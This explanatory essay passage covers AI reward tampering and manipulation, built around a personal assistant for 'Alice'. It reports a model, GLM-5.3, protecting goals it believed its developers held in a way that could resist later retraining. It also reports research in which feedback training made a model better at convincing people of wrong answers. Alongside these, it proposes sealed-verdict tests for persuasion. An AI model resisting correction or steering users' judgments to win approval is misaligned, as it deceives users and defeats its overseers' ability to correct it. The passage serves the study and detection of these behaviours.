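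GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were what its developers wanted. That belief could be wrong or out of date, so protecting those goals is not quite the same as serving the developers, and it is not simple obedience to a reward either. If Alice's assistant protected its idea of what she wanted on Monday, it might behave well in every test and still resist training meant to teach it what she wanted on Tuesday. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reasoning about graders during training. They consider such reasoning most worrying while a model is still being trained, so they recommend looking for it throughout training and not only in the finished model.

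### From blocks to people

In the apple world, a program wrote the true reward, so researchers could subtract it from the reward the agent read. Kumar and colleagues explain how their framework would apply to a personal assistant. The true reward would be the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation, and corruption would be the difference between those preferences and what the user reports. Nobody can measure the idealised preferences directly, so no test with Alice can fully reproduce the apple world's comparison.

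An agent can also collect apples without going near the blocks. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be more common when the feedback depends on things the agent has to handle to do its job. Alice's assistant has to talk to her to do its job, and her opinion is its feedback, so it can't avoid the feedback channel the way an apple-collecting agent can.

Simulated users make experiments cheaper, but they may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Williams and colleagues didn't test their chatbots on people, partly because encouraging somebody's drug use would have been unethical. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that used human judges and less dangerous tasks. After training on human feedback, a model became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. The share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for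 questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

Alice's tester could do something similar. Before the assistant says anything about a letter, Alice would read it in full and seal her verdict in an envelope that the assistant can't see. The tester would then alter the log and compare what the assistant does with the sealed verdict. To test for persuasion, the tester needs letters Alice hasn't read. Alice would decide on each one from the assistant's summary, then read the whole letter with a friend and decide again. If she often reversed her approvals but rarely her rejections, the summaries would probably be steering her towards "approve".
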